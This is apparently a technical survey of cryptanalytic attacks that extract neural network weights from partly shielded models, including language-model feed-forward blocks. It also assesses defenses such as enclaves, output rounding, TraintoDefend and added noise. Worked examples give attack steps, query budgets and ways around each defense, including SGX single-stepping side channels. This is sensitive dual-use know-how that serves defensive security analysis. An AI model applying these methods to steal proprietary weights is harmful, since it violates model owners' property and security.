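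The tests used networks with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. After finding a critical point, the basic method used 1,570 queries per neuron, for a base point and 784 small steps on each side of the critical point. The single-output method used 6,268. In 32-bit arithmetic on trained networks, the largest error in a neuron's normalized weights and bias had a median of 0.0008 with the basic method and 0.004 with the single-output method. In 16-bit arithmetic, both methods did badly on trained networks, with a median error of 0.22, and only 1.1% of attempted crossings were usable. The experiments only recovered signatures, so they don't establish that the method extracts a whole network.

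For a block with one hidden layer, the missing sign is easy to work around. If h is the neuron's value before ReLU, then ReLU(h) = ReLU(−h) + h. A wrong guess about which side is active therefore changes the copy's output by a linear function, which an attacker can correct with one more regression.

Joint shielding mainly increases the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose a block has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 hidden ReLU neurons, the dimensions of a feed-forward block in LLaMA-3-8B. At 2 × 4,097 queries per neuron, measuring the slopes takes about 117 million queries, in addition to those needed to find the critical points. An exposed linear layer with the same inputs takes only 4,097 queries. However, the owner of a device can query it continuously unless the enclave limits queries.

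### Smooth, gated and wide layers

LLaMA-3-8B does not use ReLU. Language models mostly use GELU or the similar SiLU, which bend gradually and have no critical points. This smoothness does not necessarily protect the weights. Until 2025, published attacks concentrated on ReLU, which gave some support to the idea that smooth activations were safer.

Attacks soon covered more activation functions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, attacked PReLU, a ReLU variant with a learned slope for negative values. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, added leaky ReLU, ELU, HardTanh and a step function, with attacks for raw outputs and for labels.

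Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extended the approach to GELU, SiLU, SELU and sigmoid. They use the fact that these functions are nearly linear outside a narrow region. GELU, for example, turns 4 into 3.9999 and −4 into −0.0001, so away from zero it is almost identical to ReLU. Their attack compares the nearly linear zones on either side of the narrow region and uses higher derivatives to study the region itself. For several functions, they found signatures easier to recover than with ReLU. They could also identify an activation function that the vendor had kept secret. They conclude that using a smooth activation function or keeping the function secret is not effective protection.

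An attacker who controls the enclave's input tensors can multiply an input by 1,000, making the activation function's bend narrow relative to the input. The enclave can prevent this by including the normalization step that language models usually place before each block, which rescales the input to a standard size.

Another approach measures the bend directly. In a block with hidden weight vectors wᵢ, biases bᵢ, outgoing weights cₖᵢ and activation function σ, the matrix of second derivatives of output k is

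Σᵢ cₖᵢ σ″(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Every output's matrix is a weighted sum of the same pieces wᵢwᵢᵀ, so an attacker can measure many of these matrices and look for the directions they share. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) applies this idea to trained GELU and SiLU blocks with chosen inputs and raw outputs. The problem is harder in these blocks because they have more neurons than inputs, so the directions overlap. Precision also matters more because estimating a second derivative means dividing by the square of a small step, which magnifies rounding errors more than measuring a slope does.

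LLaMA models use gated blocks, in which each hidden neuron multiplies SiLU(g·x) by a second linear term, u·x. An attacker can eliminate the activation function by sending x and then −x and adding the two replies. Because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, each neuron contributes its outgoing weights times (g·x)(u·x) to the sum, which is therefore a quadratic function of x.

With 4,096 inputs, that quadratic function has about 8.4 million coefficients per output. An attacker can recover them using inputs with one or two nonzero entries, and each query serves every output. The quadratic part constrains all three weight matrices, though it isn't the whole block. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) bases its attack on this comparison. The attack requires a block that has no biases and that the attacker can query in isolation. LLaMA's feed-forward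 blocks have no biases, and a shield that encloses only one block lets the attacker query it in isolation.

Wide layers hinder the attacker only deeper in the block. An attacker who has recovered the first hidden layer probes the second by changing the block's input. With d inputs, small changes can move the hidden activations in at most d directions, so one critical point gives too few equations if the hidden layer is wider than d. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, overcame this by combining measurements from several points, and extracted all the parameters of networks with widening layers and smooth, unbounded activation functions.

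Their attack exploits the whole-number arithmetic often used in cryptographic inference, which wraps around on overflow like a car's odometer. The wraparound produces sudden jumps even when the activation function is smooth. They note that Asselineau and colleagues' method doesn't need such jumps, but it requires high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't wrap around, so an enclave that uses it avoids the easier attack. Output precision therefore still matters a good deal for smooth functions.

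### Reading activation functions through instruction counts

All these attacks use the block's outputs. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered weights from an SGX enclave without looking at the outputs. Their target was a network that predicts medical insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, with 1,100 weights and 100 biases, and used the exponential function as its activation.

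The leak was in how the enclave computed the exponential. The standard code takes different paths for different inputs. For inputs above about 88.72, the result is too large to store, and the function returns after 17 instructions, far fewer than a normal calculation takes. SGX hides the enclave's data from the operating system but lets the operating system interrupt the enclave. Spielman and colleagues used a tool called SGX-Step to interrupt it after every instruction and record which 4-kilobyte page of memory it was using. From this they could count the instructions spent on each neuron without a clock or physical access to the machine.

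They then varied one input by binary search until a neuron was at the boundary between two paths. At that point the neuron's weighted sum equals a known threshold, which gives one linear equation. A neuron with 11 weights and a bias needs 12 equations, so the layer took 12 × 100 × S queries, where S is the number of search steps.

| Search steps | Queries | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
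| 20 | 24,000 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 30,000 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 55 | 66,000 | 0.04% | 15% |

They recovered all 1,200 parameters, although a few were much less accurate than the rest. Collecting three more equations than necessary reduced the largest error by 28% at 25 steps.

The attack is weaker beyond the first layer. In a second network, which used sigmoid neurons, the attackers could send only values between 0 and 1 into the second layer. They found 35 threshold equations for a neuron with five unknowns but couldn't solve them because they couldn't determine the signs. Normalizing the inputs would also slow the attack, and limiting queries would make it harder.

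Rounding the outputs, adding noise to them or returning only a label would have made no difference here. Joint shielding also has a drawback. It moves the activation function into the enclave, and this is the step most likely to follow different execution paths for different secret values. Whether that creates a leak can depend on details that nobody chose for security. In the TensorFlow version that Spielman and colleagues tested, ReLU was safe with the compiler's default settings but leaked with optimization switched off. Sigmoid was vulnerable in PyTorch but not in full TensorFlow. Other researchers have stepped through code protected by AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX in the same way, so the problem isn't confined to SGX.

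The remedy is code that runs the same instructions for every input. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) wrote such versions of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish (another name for SiLU) for a small Arm processor. For the smooth functions, their code always evaluates the same formula, a ratio of two polynomials, and then selects the result with bit operations instead of a branch. All five functions took 108 clock cycles on every input tested between −500 and 500. Tyvodar and colleagues also tested adding random delays instead, but an attacker with reference timings could still tell the functions apart. Intel's AEX-Notify feature blocks single-stepping on recent processors, but it doesn't hide which pages the enclave uses.

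### Memory and latency

Joint shielding needs more enclave memory than shielding one layer because the enclave must hold every matrix in the block. A feed-forward block in LLaMA-3-8B has three matrices of 112 MB each, or 336 MB together. At 8 bits per weight the block takes 168 MB, still more than the 128 MB of a first-generation SGX enclave. At 4 bits it takes 84 MB, which fits in that enclave but exceeds the 16 to 64 MB listed for TrustZone.

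Shielding the activation function together with its linear layers avoids some data transfer. Designs that run linear layers outside the shielded environment and activation functions inside it cross the boundary at every activation function, and Mao and colleagues found that such designs spend considerable time transferring data. A jointly shielded block needs one entry and one exit.

Wu and colleagues' timings for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same dimensions, allow a rough estimate of the delay. One feed-forward block holds about 2.5% of the weights in the model's 32 layers. If computing time is proportional to the number of weights, the enclave's CPU takes about 0.76 seconds for the block, compared with 30.06 seconds for the whole model. The first word of the reply would then arrive after about 2.65 seconds instead of 1.94, more than a third later, not counting transfer time. Shielding all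 32 feed-forward blocks would take about 5.3 GB at 8 bits per weight and 24 seconds of enclave computation, which is most of the time needed to run the entire model inside.

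## Rounding the outputs of a ReLU network

When a ReLU function sits between two shielded linear layers, the attacker has to find critical points and measure how the slope of the output changes there. These measurements compare nearly equal outputs, so losing a few digits should hinder the attack much more than it hinders regression on a single linear layer. Rounding stops the original form of the attack and barely affects the user. But an attacker who expects rounding can take larger steps, which is enough to copy small networks from finely rounded outputs.

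### The attack on exact outputs

The attack by Carlini and colleagues has four steps for a network with one hidden layer. The two-neuron network from the previous section can illustrate them, using only its first output:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5) − ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂ − 6) + 1

The attacker knows that the network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, but knows none of the weights or biases.

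First, the attacker looks for critical points by picking a line through the input space and measuring the slope of the output at both ends. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches somewhere between them. On the line x₂ = 4, the output at x₁ = −2 is −7 and falls by 1 per unit. At x₁ = 4 it is 5 and rises by 5 per unit. The attacker then extends the two straight pieces until they meet, which is quicker than repeatedly halving the line to find the switching point. They meet at x₁ = 1, where both give an output of −10. A query at (1, 4) does return −10, which suggests that only one neuron switches on this stretch. If several did, the output would normally differ from this value, and the attacker would split the line and try again.

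Second, the attacker measures the slope along each input on both sides of the critical point. As in the previous section's calculation at (1, 4), the slopes differ by (6, −4), because the other neuron's contribution is the same on both sides and cancels. This gives the neuron's signature, which consists of weights of 3 and −2 and a bias of 5, up to a common factor.

In practice, Carlini and colleagues step away from the critical point in both directions along each input axis. This allows larger steps but loses the relative signs of the weights. They recover the signs by stepping along two axes at once, since the two contributions add up if the weights have the same sign and partly cancel if they don't.

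Third, the attacker determines on which side of the critical point the neuron is active, because (3, −2, 5) and (−3, 2, −5) switch at the same inputs. To do this, the attacker changes the input by (2/7, −1/14), which changes this neuron's value by 1 and keeps the other neuron's value fixed. This step raises the output from −10 to −8, while the opposite step leaves it at −10, so the neuron is active in the first direction. Such a step may not exist if the layer has more neurons than inputs. The attacker can then try every combination of signs, but each extra neuron doubles the work.

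Finally, the attacker solves for the last layer. Knowing the hidden layer, they can compute both neurons' values for any input. The output is a linear function of those values, so ordinary regression gives the remaining numbers (2, −1 and 1).

In a deeper network, errors grow from one layer to the next. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. They reduced the errors by finding many critical points for the same neuron and solving for its weights again. Depth is now less of an obstacle. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) consistently extracted at least eight layers from networks trained on small images, partly by improving numerical precision.

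### What rounding removes

The attack takes small steps to avoid crossing a second neuron's switching point. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, 2026), a student project at MIT, describes steps of around 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Where the slope is 5, a step of 10⁻⁶ changes the output by 5 × 10⁻⁶. In 64-bit arithmetic, numbers near 10 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so the attacker can read this change to nine digits.

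Noman and colleagues kept the computation at full precision and rounded only the final output, to the nearest multiple of

s = 2^(1−N).

They call N the number of bits. It sets the size of the rounding step, regardless of the range of the outputs. At N = 8 the step is 1/128, one-eighth the size of the 8-bit step in the earlier linear-layer example.

At N = 16 the rounding step is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, six times the change the attacker is trying to measure. Both outputs usually round to the same number, so the slope appears to be zero. Occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the slope appears to be about 30.

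At N = 32 the step is only 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the change is still visible, but the measured slope can be wrong by almost 0.0005. Carlini and colleagues' method combines several measurements of the same neuron, and it matches them by checking that their scaled weights agree to within about 10⁻⁵. Errors of 0.0005 can easily make that check fail.

Noman and colleagues explain the failure differently. They say the attack relies on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less, which rounding at N = 32 would erase. However, they also give the size of the signal in the weight measurement as about 10⁻⁶, roughly 2,000 times the rounding step. For that part of the attack, rounding probably corrupts the signal without erasing it.

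They ran the original attack on three small networks with three random seeds each, so there were nine runs at every setting.

| N | Rounding step s | Mean relative output error | Successful runs, original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10⁻¹⁹ | – | 8 of 9 |
| 32 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 |
| 16 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | about 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 |
| 4 | 0.125 | a few percent | 0 of 9 |

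Noman and colleagues describe the error at N = 32 as smaller than the rounding noise of 64-bit arithmetic. This can't be right, since the error is one part in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) and 64-bit numbers resolve relative differences of about 10⁻¹⁶, a million times smaller. Their practical point still holds, because hardly any user of a classifier or language model would notice an error that small.

Rounding the weights instead of the outputs gave much less protection. The original attack still worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights and failed only at 8 bits. Rounding the weights slightly changes the function the network computes, but that function is still exactly piecewise linear, so the attack recovers it.

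### Measuring slopes over wide intervals

A ReLU network is exactly linear between switching points, so an attacker can measure its slope over any distance that doesn't cross one. Noman and colleagues based their adapted attack, step-spacing, on this.

Take a point x and a direction d, and suppose that the network is linear with slope g between x − Rd and x + Rd. The true outputs at the two ends differ by 2Rg. Rounding moves each output by at most s/2, so the difference between the rounded outputs is within s of 2Rg. The attacker divides this difference by 2R to estimate the slope, which gives

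error in the slope ≤ s/(2R).

The attacker can therefore make up for a coarser rounding step with a wider window. Abad and colleagues give a more general bound. If each output is off by at most η and the ends of the window lie at distances h₊ and h₋ from the starting point, the error is at most 2η/(h₊ + h₋). Setting η to s/2 and both distances to R gives the same bound as above.

The two-neuron network illustrates this at N = 8. Along the line x₂ = 4, the slope to the right of x₁ = 1 is 5. The attacker centers a window on x₁ = 3 and widens it.

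| Half-width R | Rounding steps between the two outputs | Estimated slope | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 7.81 | 3.9 |
| 0.016 | 20 | 4.88 | 0.24 |
| 0.064 | 82 | 5.005 | 0.061 |
| 4.096 | 3,633 | 3.46 | bound does not apply |

The last window is so wide that it extends past the critical point at x₁ = 1, and the result mixes the slopes on both sides. To detect this, the attack also queries the middle of the window. If the network is linear across the window, the middle output should be close to the average of the outputs at the two ends. In the last row, the two differ by about 804 rounding steps, so the attack rejects the window.

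Noman and colleagues start with a small window and quadruple it until the two outputs are at least 64 rounding steps apart, which keeps the relative error below about 1.6%. If the window reaches a switching point first, they accept a difference of as few as four steps and abandon the point if the difference is smaller.

The rest of the attack no longer needs exact critical points. It samples inputs along random lines, estimates the slope along every input axis at each sample, and subtracts the slopes of neighboring samples. If one neuron has switched between two samples, the difference is a multiple of its weights. The attack collects about 200 such differences, groups those that point in nearly the same direction, and takes the median of each group. It then searches for the signs and fits the last layer to the rounded outputs by regression.

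### The threshold between 16 and 18 bits

Noman and colleagues counted a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the network's output. This is a lenient standard. By comparison, Carlini and colleagues' copy of a 4,020-parameter network was never off by more than about 7 × 10⁻¹³. The table gives the number of useful copies in three runs. The notation 20-10-1 means 20 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output.

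| Network | N = 32 | N = 24 | N = 20 | N = 18 | N = 16 | N = 14 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-10-1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 40-20-1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At N = 32 the best copies had a relative error of around 10⁻⁴, so they were nearly functionally equivalent to the original on the test inputs. At N = 20 the error was still below 10%. The threshold is less sharp for the larger network, where one run failed at N = 18 and one succeeded at N = 16. The claim in the paper's abstract that every run succeeded at 18 bits or more is therefore slightly wrong.

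The threshold for the smaller network didn't move when the attack used different numbers of lines or samples per line, or a different rule for grouping the results. The relative error stayed between 0.02 and 0.30 at N = 18 and never fell below 0.6 at N = 16.

They also tried a wider network, 80-40-1, with a single seed.

| N | Relative error of the copy | Queries (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.12 | 7.7 |
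| 20 | 0.11 | 9.0 |
| 18 | 0.35 | 12.2 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 47.8 |
| 4 | attack failed | 46.1 |

Even the run with the fewest queries needed far more than an attack on exact outputs. Carlini and colleagues used about 370,000 queries to extract a network of 4,020 parameters, slightly more than the 3,281 here. Rounding at N = 32 thus multiplied the number of queries by about 20 and left the attacker with a much worse copy.

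The error hardly changed between N = 32 and N = 20, although the rounding step grew by a factor of 4,096. Something other than rounding must have limited the attack's accuracy at those settings. One possible cause is that the attack calculates each bias from the midpoint between two samples, which is only close to the exact switching point.

### Is eight bits safe?

Noman and colleagues conclude that a defender should round to N = 16 or coarser, and that N = 8 is safe and practical for applications that can tolerate an output error of 10⁻³. But they also report a counterexample, from a single-seed run of the attack extended to a network with two hidden layers (10-15-15-1). The relative error of the copy was 11.7% at N = 32, 12.2% at N = 16 and 11.4% at N = 8. The attack failed only at N = 4, where it found too few slope changes.

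A single run can't establish how often the attack works at N = 8, but it does show that N = 8 isn't safe for every network. The main reason for caution about this result is that success was measured by relative error. If a network's output hardly varies, even a copy that always returns the average has a low relative error. Errors in the recovered weights would be better evidence.

The attack depends on how many rounding steps the output crosses before a neuron switches, so the bound gives no reason to expect the same threshold in every network. Multiplying a network's last layer by 256 has the same effect on the attack as rounding eight bits more finely. A network with steep slopes therefore needs coarser rounding than one with gentle slopes for the same protection.

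The proposed explanation for the threshold is also doubtful. Noman and colleagues argue that at N = 16 the window can't be wide enough to cross many rounding steps and still avoid every switching point. This must happen at some level of rounding, but 16 bits seems too fine. With random weights and inputs, the nearest switching point in a 20-10-1 network is typically about half a unit away along an input axis. With a slope of 0.1, the output crosses 64 rounding steps at N = 16 within a window 0.02 wide, which should almost always fit. At N = 8 the window would have to be 5 wide and would rarely fit. Unless the slopes in the test networks were far smaller than 0.1, the failure at N = 16 is probably due more to this implementation than to rounding.

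A better attack also seems possible. As an input moves along a line, the rounded output stays constant and then jumps to the next multiple of s. Each jump happens where the unrounded output is exactly halfway between two multiples, so an attacker who finds two jumps knows the exact unrounded output at two points.

In the example at N = 8, two neighboring jumps near x₁ = 3 are 0.0015625 apart. The true output changes by one rounding step, 0.0078125, between them, so the slope is exactly 0.0078125 / 0.0015625 = 5. The attacker can locate each jump by bisection, and 30 queries narrow its position by a factor of a billion. About 60 queries would thus give the slope to roughly eight digits, from a window some 80 times narrower than the one that gave 5.005.

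Noman and colleagues point out that the jumps have this property, but they estimate the slope using only the rounded values at the ends of the window. They did not test an attack that locates the jumps. Such an attack would need a window wide enough for two jumps instead of 64 rounding steps, so in principle it could tolerate about five more bits of rounding. It would also need finely adjustable inputs and an exact computation inside the enclave. A defender could interfere with it by rounding the inputs as well.

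The experiments have other limits. Noman and colleagues used single-output networks with at most about 3,300 parameters and trained them only briefly on random data. They also assumed that the attacker knows the rounding step. This assumption is mild, because every reply is a multiple of the step, so an attacker could work it out from a modest number of replies. Changing the step at random for each query would be a different defense, since it would turn the rounding error into random noise.

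### Networks that compute in 16 bits

Most large models compute in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Carlini and colleagues assumed 64 bits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing cryptanalytic attacks don't apply to the 16-bit image classifiers studied there, which are also larger than the networks those attacks targeted and have a different architecture. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues did not test this claim, which they make in passing in a paper about measuring a chip's power consumption.

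The spacing of floating-point numbers can be roughly compared with the rounding in the experiments. Standard 16-bit numbers are 2⁻¹⁰ apart between 1 and 2, which corresponds to N = 11, and 2⁻⁷ apart between 8 and 16, which corresponds to N = 8. Noman and colleagues did not test N = 11, but on networks with one hidden layer their step-spacing attack failed at N = 12, 10 and 8. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, which corresponds to N = 24, and there the attack succeeded in all six runs. Returning 32-bit outputs therefore gives a block little protection.

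This comparison understates the attacker's difficulties with 16-bit models because it covers only the final output, and the hardware also rounds intermediate results. If a running sum is 8, adding 0.003 leaves it at 8, because the next available number is 8.0078. A small change in the input can therefore be lost to rounding inside a neuron, or it can push a sum to the next available number. The output is then no longer exactly linear between switching points, and its jumps no longer mark exact values. The inputs are also limited to 16-bit numbers, which near 3 are 0.002 apart, more than the distance between the two jumps in the example.

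Abad and colleagues ran the whole computation at low precision in their tests, and the signatures they recovered at 16 bits were poor, as the previous section described. Widening the window may not help there, because the attacker has to check that the window doesn't cross a switching point, and with noisy outputs this check has to allow for some error. The attacker may then accept windows that do cross one, and widening those makes the estimate worse. Abad and colleagues identify this check as the main limitation of their wide-window methods.

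The precision of the stored weights matters less. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* lists high-precision weights among the requirements of Carlini and colleagues' attack, but the attack still worked almost perfectly when Noman and colleagues rounded the weights to 16 bits and left the arithmetic exact. Storing compact weights is therefore not a reliable defense if the vendor still computes and replies in 32 bits.

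None of these experiments extracted a complete network from 16-bit arithmetic, but they don't show that it's impossible. An attacker who only wants a working copy can train one on the outputs, which requires much less precision.

### TraintoDefend and SimBreak

Another defense leaves the outputs exact and changes how the vendor trains the network. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented it as the first defense against cryptanalytic extraction. Their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty to the training objective for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer:

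training loss = usual loss + λ × (sum of squared weight differences)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack works through the layers in order, so Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

The idea is that similar neurons switch on and off together, so the attacker can't measure them separately. If both neurons in the small example switched within a single measurement, the change in slope would be 2 × (3, −2) − (1, 4) = (5, −8), which matches neither neuron's weights.

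The argument is weaker for the very similar neurons that the penalty encourages. If two neurons have identical weights and biases, the combined change is a multiple of their shared weights, and the attacker still reads the correct ratio. The two neurons also act as one, so a copy can replace them with a single neuron. Mixing would mislead the attacker only if the neurons were different enough to distort the ratio but still switched at almost the same inputs.

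Kurian and Aysu tested 13 small networks, seven of them trained to recognize handwritten digits. The existing attack took between 14 minutes and 4 hours to extract the unprotected versions, but failed to extract any protected version within 48 hours. The digit classifiers' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and three of the seven improved slightly. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defense doesn't improve theoretical security, but say it makes the search harder in practice.

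They also calculated the probability that a random input would put the two most different neurons of a layer in different states. For one network, the defense reduced it from 0.74 to 0.0017. This is weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker, who can search for the inputs at which a neuron switches instead of relying on random ones.

The 48-hour test gave the existing attack more time without changing its method. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026) examined why the attack had failed. It found that similar neurons don't switch together at the small steps the attack uses. In six protected networks, none of about 1.6 million measurements with a step of 10^(−4.5), or roughly 0.00003, crossed more than one first-layer switching point.

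The attack failed later, when it sorted its measurements by neuron. With 784 inputs, the original rule treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if at least ten of their scaled weights agreed. Neurons with similar weights easily passed this test. In a protected network with 64 neurons in its first layer, the rule made 50,074 false matches and merged all 64 neurons into one group. It made no false matches in the corresponding unprotected network.

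The new attack, SimBreak, replaces only this rule. It finds the single scale factor that best aligns two measurements across all the weights they share, and accepts the match only if the remaining difference is small. It then checks that the biases agree under the same factor, which separates neurons that have parallel weights but switch at different places. SimBreak recovered every first-layer signature in all six networks with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the original rule had recovered none. The experiments covered only the first layer's signatures, but that layer was supposed to protect the rest.

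The same measurements suggest that combining TraintoDefend with rounding would bring little benefit. Rounding forces the attacker to take larger steps, which are more likely to cross two switching points at once. But with a step of 10⁻³, at most 3.4% of the measurements in any of the six networks crossed more than one switching point, so nearly all measurements would still isolate a single neuron.

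## Adding fresh random noise, and averaging it away

Instead of rounding its outputs, the enclave can hide their last digits by adding a perturbation, a small random number that it draws afresh for every query. Unlike a rounding error, this noise changes when the attacker repeats a query, so the attacker can average it away. An attacker who uses regression can do this without repeating any queries.

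### How repeats shrink the noise

Suppose the true output is f and the reply to query i is f + eᵢ. The noise terms eᵢ are independent of each other and have mean 0 and standard deviation σ. After k identical queries, the attacker's average is f + (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k. The variances of independent terms add up, so the sum has variance kσ², and dividing it by k divides the variance by k²:

variance of the average = kσ²/k² = σ²/k.

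Averaging k answers to the same query reduces the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/√k. A hundred repeats reduce the noise to a tenth, so the attacker needs 100 times as many queries for each extra decimal digit. If the defender doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many queries, while an honest user who asks once gets twice the error.

### Measuring a slope through the noise

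Against a ReLU block, the attacker measures slopes as in the step-spacing attack, by dividing the difference between the outputs at x + Rd and x − Rd by 2R. If the attacker averages k replies at each end, the difference has variance 2σ²/k. The typical error e in the slope is then σ/(R√(2k)), which gives

k = σ²/(2R²e²).

For noise of σ = 0.01, a half-width of R = 0.1 and a target error of e = 0.001, k is 0.0001/(2 × 0.01 × 0.000001) = 5,000. The attacker needs 5,000 queries at each end, or 10,000 per slope. A window ten times wider reduces this to 50 at each end, if it contains no switching point.

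For a neuron with 784 inputs, the attacker must estimate 784 slopes on each side of the critical point, which takes about 15.7 million queries with the noise. The basic method of Abad and colleagues used 1,570 queries on exact outputs. The noise multiplies the number of queries by 10,000, but at a thousand queries per second the attack would still take less than five hours per neuron.

The attacker may be able to avoid most of these queries by changing all the inputs at once, each by +R or −R at random, and fitting all 784 slopes together. Every query then helps estimate every slope, so 10,000 queries are enough for all of them. However, these points are 28 times farther from the center (the square root of 784) and may lie beyond a switching point. If the attacker has to make the steps 28 times smaller to avoid this, the method no longer saves any queries.

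### Regression needs no repeats

A linear layer has no switching points, so the attacker can use any inputs. The formula for the error per weight, σ/√(m − d − 1), applies more exactly to fresh noise than to rounding. Each query has its own noise, and the fit averages over all the queries even if no two inputs are the same.

The earlier layer has 4,096 inputs, outputs of typical size 1 and weights of typical size 1/64. If the enclave adds noise of σ = 0.1 to each output, the thief's weight estimates are typically off by 10% of a typical weight after 8,192 queries, and by 0.64% after a million. On new inputs, the copy made from a million queries is off by about 0.006, while the replies honest users get from the enclave are off by 0.1.

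In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) point out that regression methods naturally tolerate noise, so an attacker doesn't need to repeat queries to average it away. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) shows that for a linear function with independent noise, the number of queries needed grows in inverse proportion to the squared error the attacker will accept.

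### What the defender can change about the noise

A defender who knows this will try noise that is harder to average away. The table shows how well the main options work against an attacker who repeats one input and against one who averages over many different inputs.

| Perturbation | Do repeats remove it? | Does averaging over different inputs remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh independent noise | Yes | Yes |
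| Noise fixed for each input, stored or computed from a secret key | No | Yes |
| Stochastic rounding | Yes | Yes |
| Constant offset | No | No, but it affects only the bias of a linear layer |
| Slowly drifting noise | Slowly | Yes for the weights, slowly for the bias |
| Random labels near a decision boundary | Yes, unless the server stores its replies | Yes, if the errors are symmetric |

**Fixed noise.** The enclave can store the noise it used for each input, or compute it from the input and a secret key with a keyed hash function, which needs no storage. The same input then always gets the same reply, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker. But changing the last digit of one input value produces new, unrelated noise, so the attacker can instead query many pairs of points placed symmetrically around x. In a linear region the true outputs of each pair average to f(x), so averaging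 all the replies still gives an estimate of f(x).

The defender might therefore round the input before computing the noise, so that all inputs in a small cell share one noise value, but this makes the defense weaker because the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one output from another in the same cell. If the outputs have full precision, the attacker can then measure exact slopes within a single cell. Noise that varies smoothly with the input has a similar problem, because it hardly changes between two close points.

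**Stochastic rounding** rounds an output up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on where the output lies between two levels. An output of 2.3 becomes 2 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, so the replies average to exactly 2.3. This is equivalent to adding uniform dither one step wide before ordinary rounding. Noman and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an attacker could recover the average by repeating a query, and that the only question is how many repeats are needed.

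With a step of 1/128, the setting they call N = 8, the randomized rounding error has a standard deviation of at most half a step, or 0.0039. By the slope formula, with the same R and e as above, the attacker needs at most 763 repeats at each end. Deterministic rounding with the same step can leave an error of up to 0.039 in that slope, however often the attacker repeats the two queries. Randomizing the rounding therefore makes it a weaker defense against an attacker who can repeat queries.

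**Constant offsets.** Averaging does not remove bias from the noise, so the attacker learns the function together with its offset. Wang and colleagues compared perturbations that give the user the same squared error. They proved that, against an attacker who predicts by averaging the nearest recorded replies, no perturbation beats a constant offset by more than a constant factor.

Adding a constant offset protects weights less than it seems to. The offset cancels when an attacker computes slopes, and in a regression it changes only the bias, not the weights. The copy's outputs are off by the same amount as the service's, and one example with a known correct answer is enough to correct the copy.

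Wang and colleagues also studied long-memory noise, in which the correlation between the noise in two replies k queries apart falls like k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. The variance of an average of n replies then falls like n^(−γ), instead of 1/n as with independent noise. With γ = 0.5, halving the standard deviation of the average takes 16 times as many queries instead of 4.

The attacker can also get around this by alternating between the two ends of a window, so that the slow drift cancels in the difference. For a linear layer, inputs drawn independently with mean 0 have the same effect, since each noise term is multiplied by an unrelated random input. The weight errors then shrink at the usual rate, and only the bias converges slowly. Wang and colleagues note that a defender who sees all the queries in advance can correlate the noise according to the input values, but one who must reply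 immediately can only correlate it according to the order of the queries, which may let the attacker learn faster. This limit applies to an enclave in a running model, which has to reply immediately.

Noise can be designed for a particular attack. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the most effective perturbations depended on all the queries together. Order Disguise, for example, leads an attacker who fits polynomials to choose too high a degree. It was the only perturbation in that experiment that caused more error for the attacker than for the user. But the attacker had to choose the degree from the data, whereas the owner of a shielded model usually knows the architecture.

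The closest experiment to a shielded layer used a linear function with 40 inputs, 25 of which had no effect on the output. The defender shifted the replies so that the irrelevant inputs appeared to matter, and the attacker selected the wrong inputs. The attacker had 50 queries, barely more than the number of unknowns, and the defender again saw all of them before replying. A layer in a language model receives far more queries and has few if any inputs with zero weight that could serve as decoys.

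Noise that averaging cannot remove is effectively a change to the function, and users receive the changed function too. An attacker with enough queries can learn that function and get a copy about as good as the service, even if the true weights remain secret.

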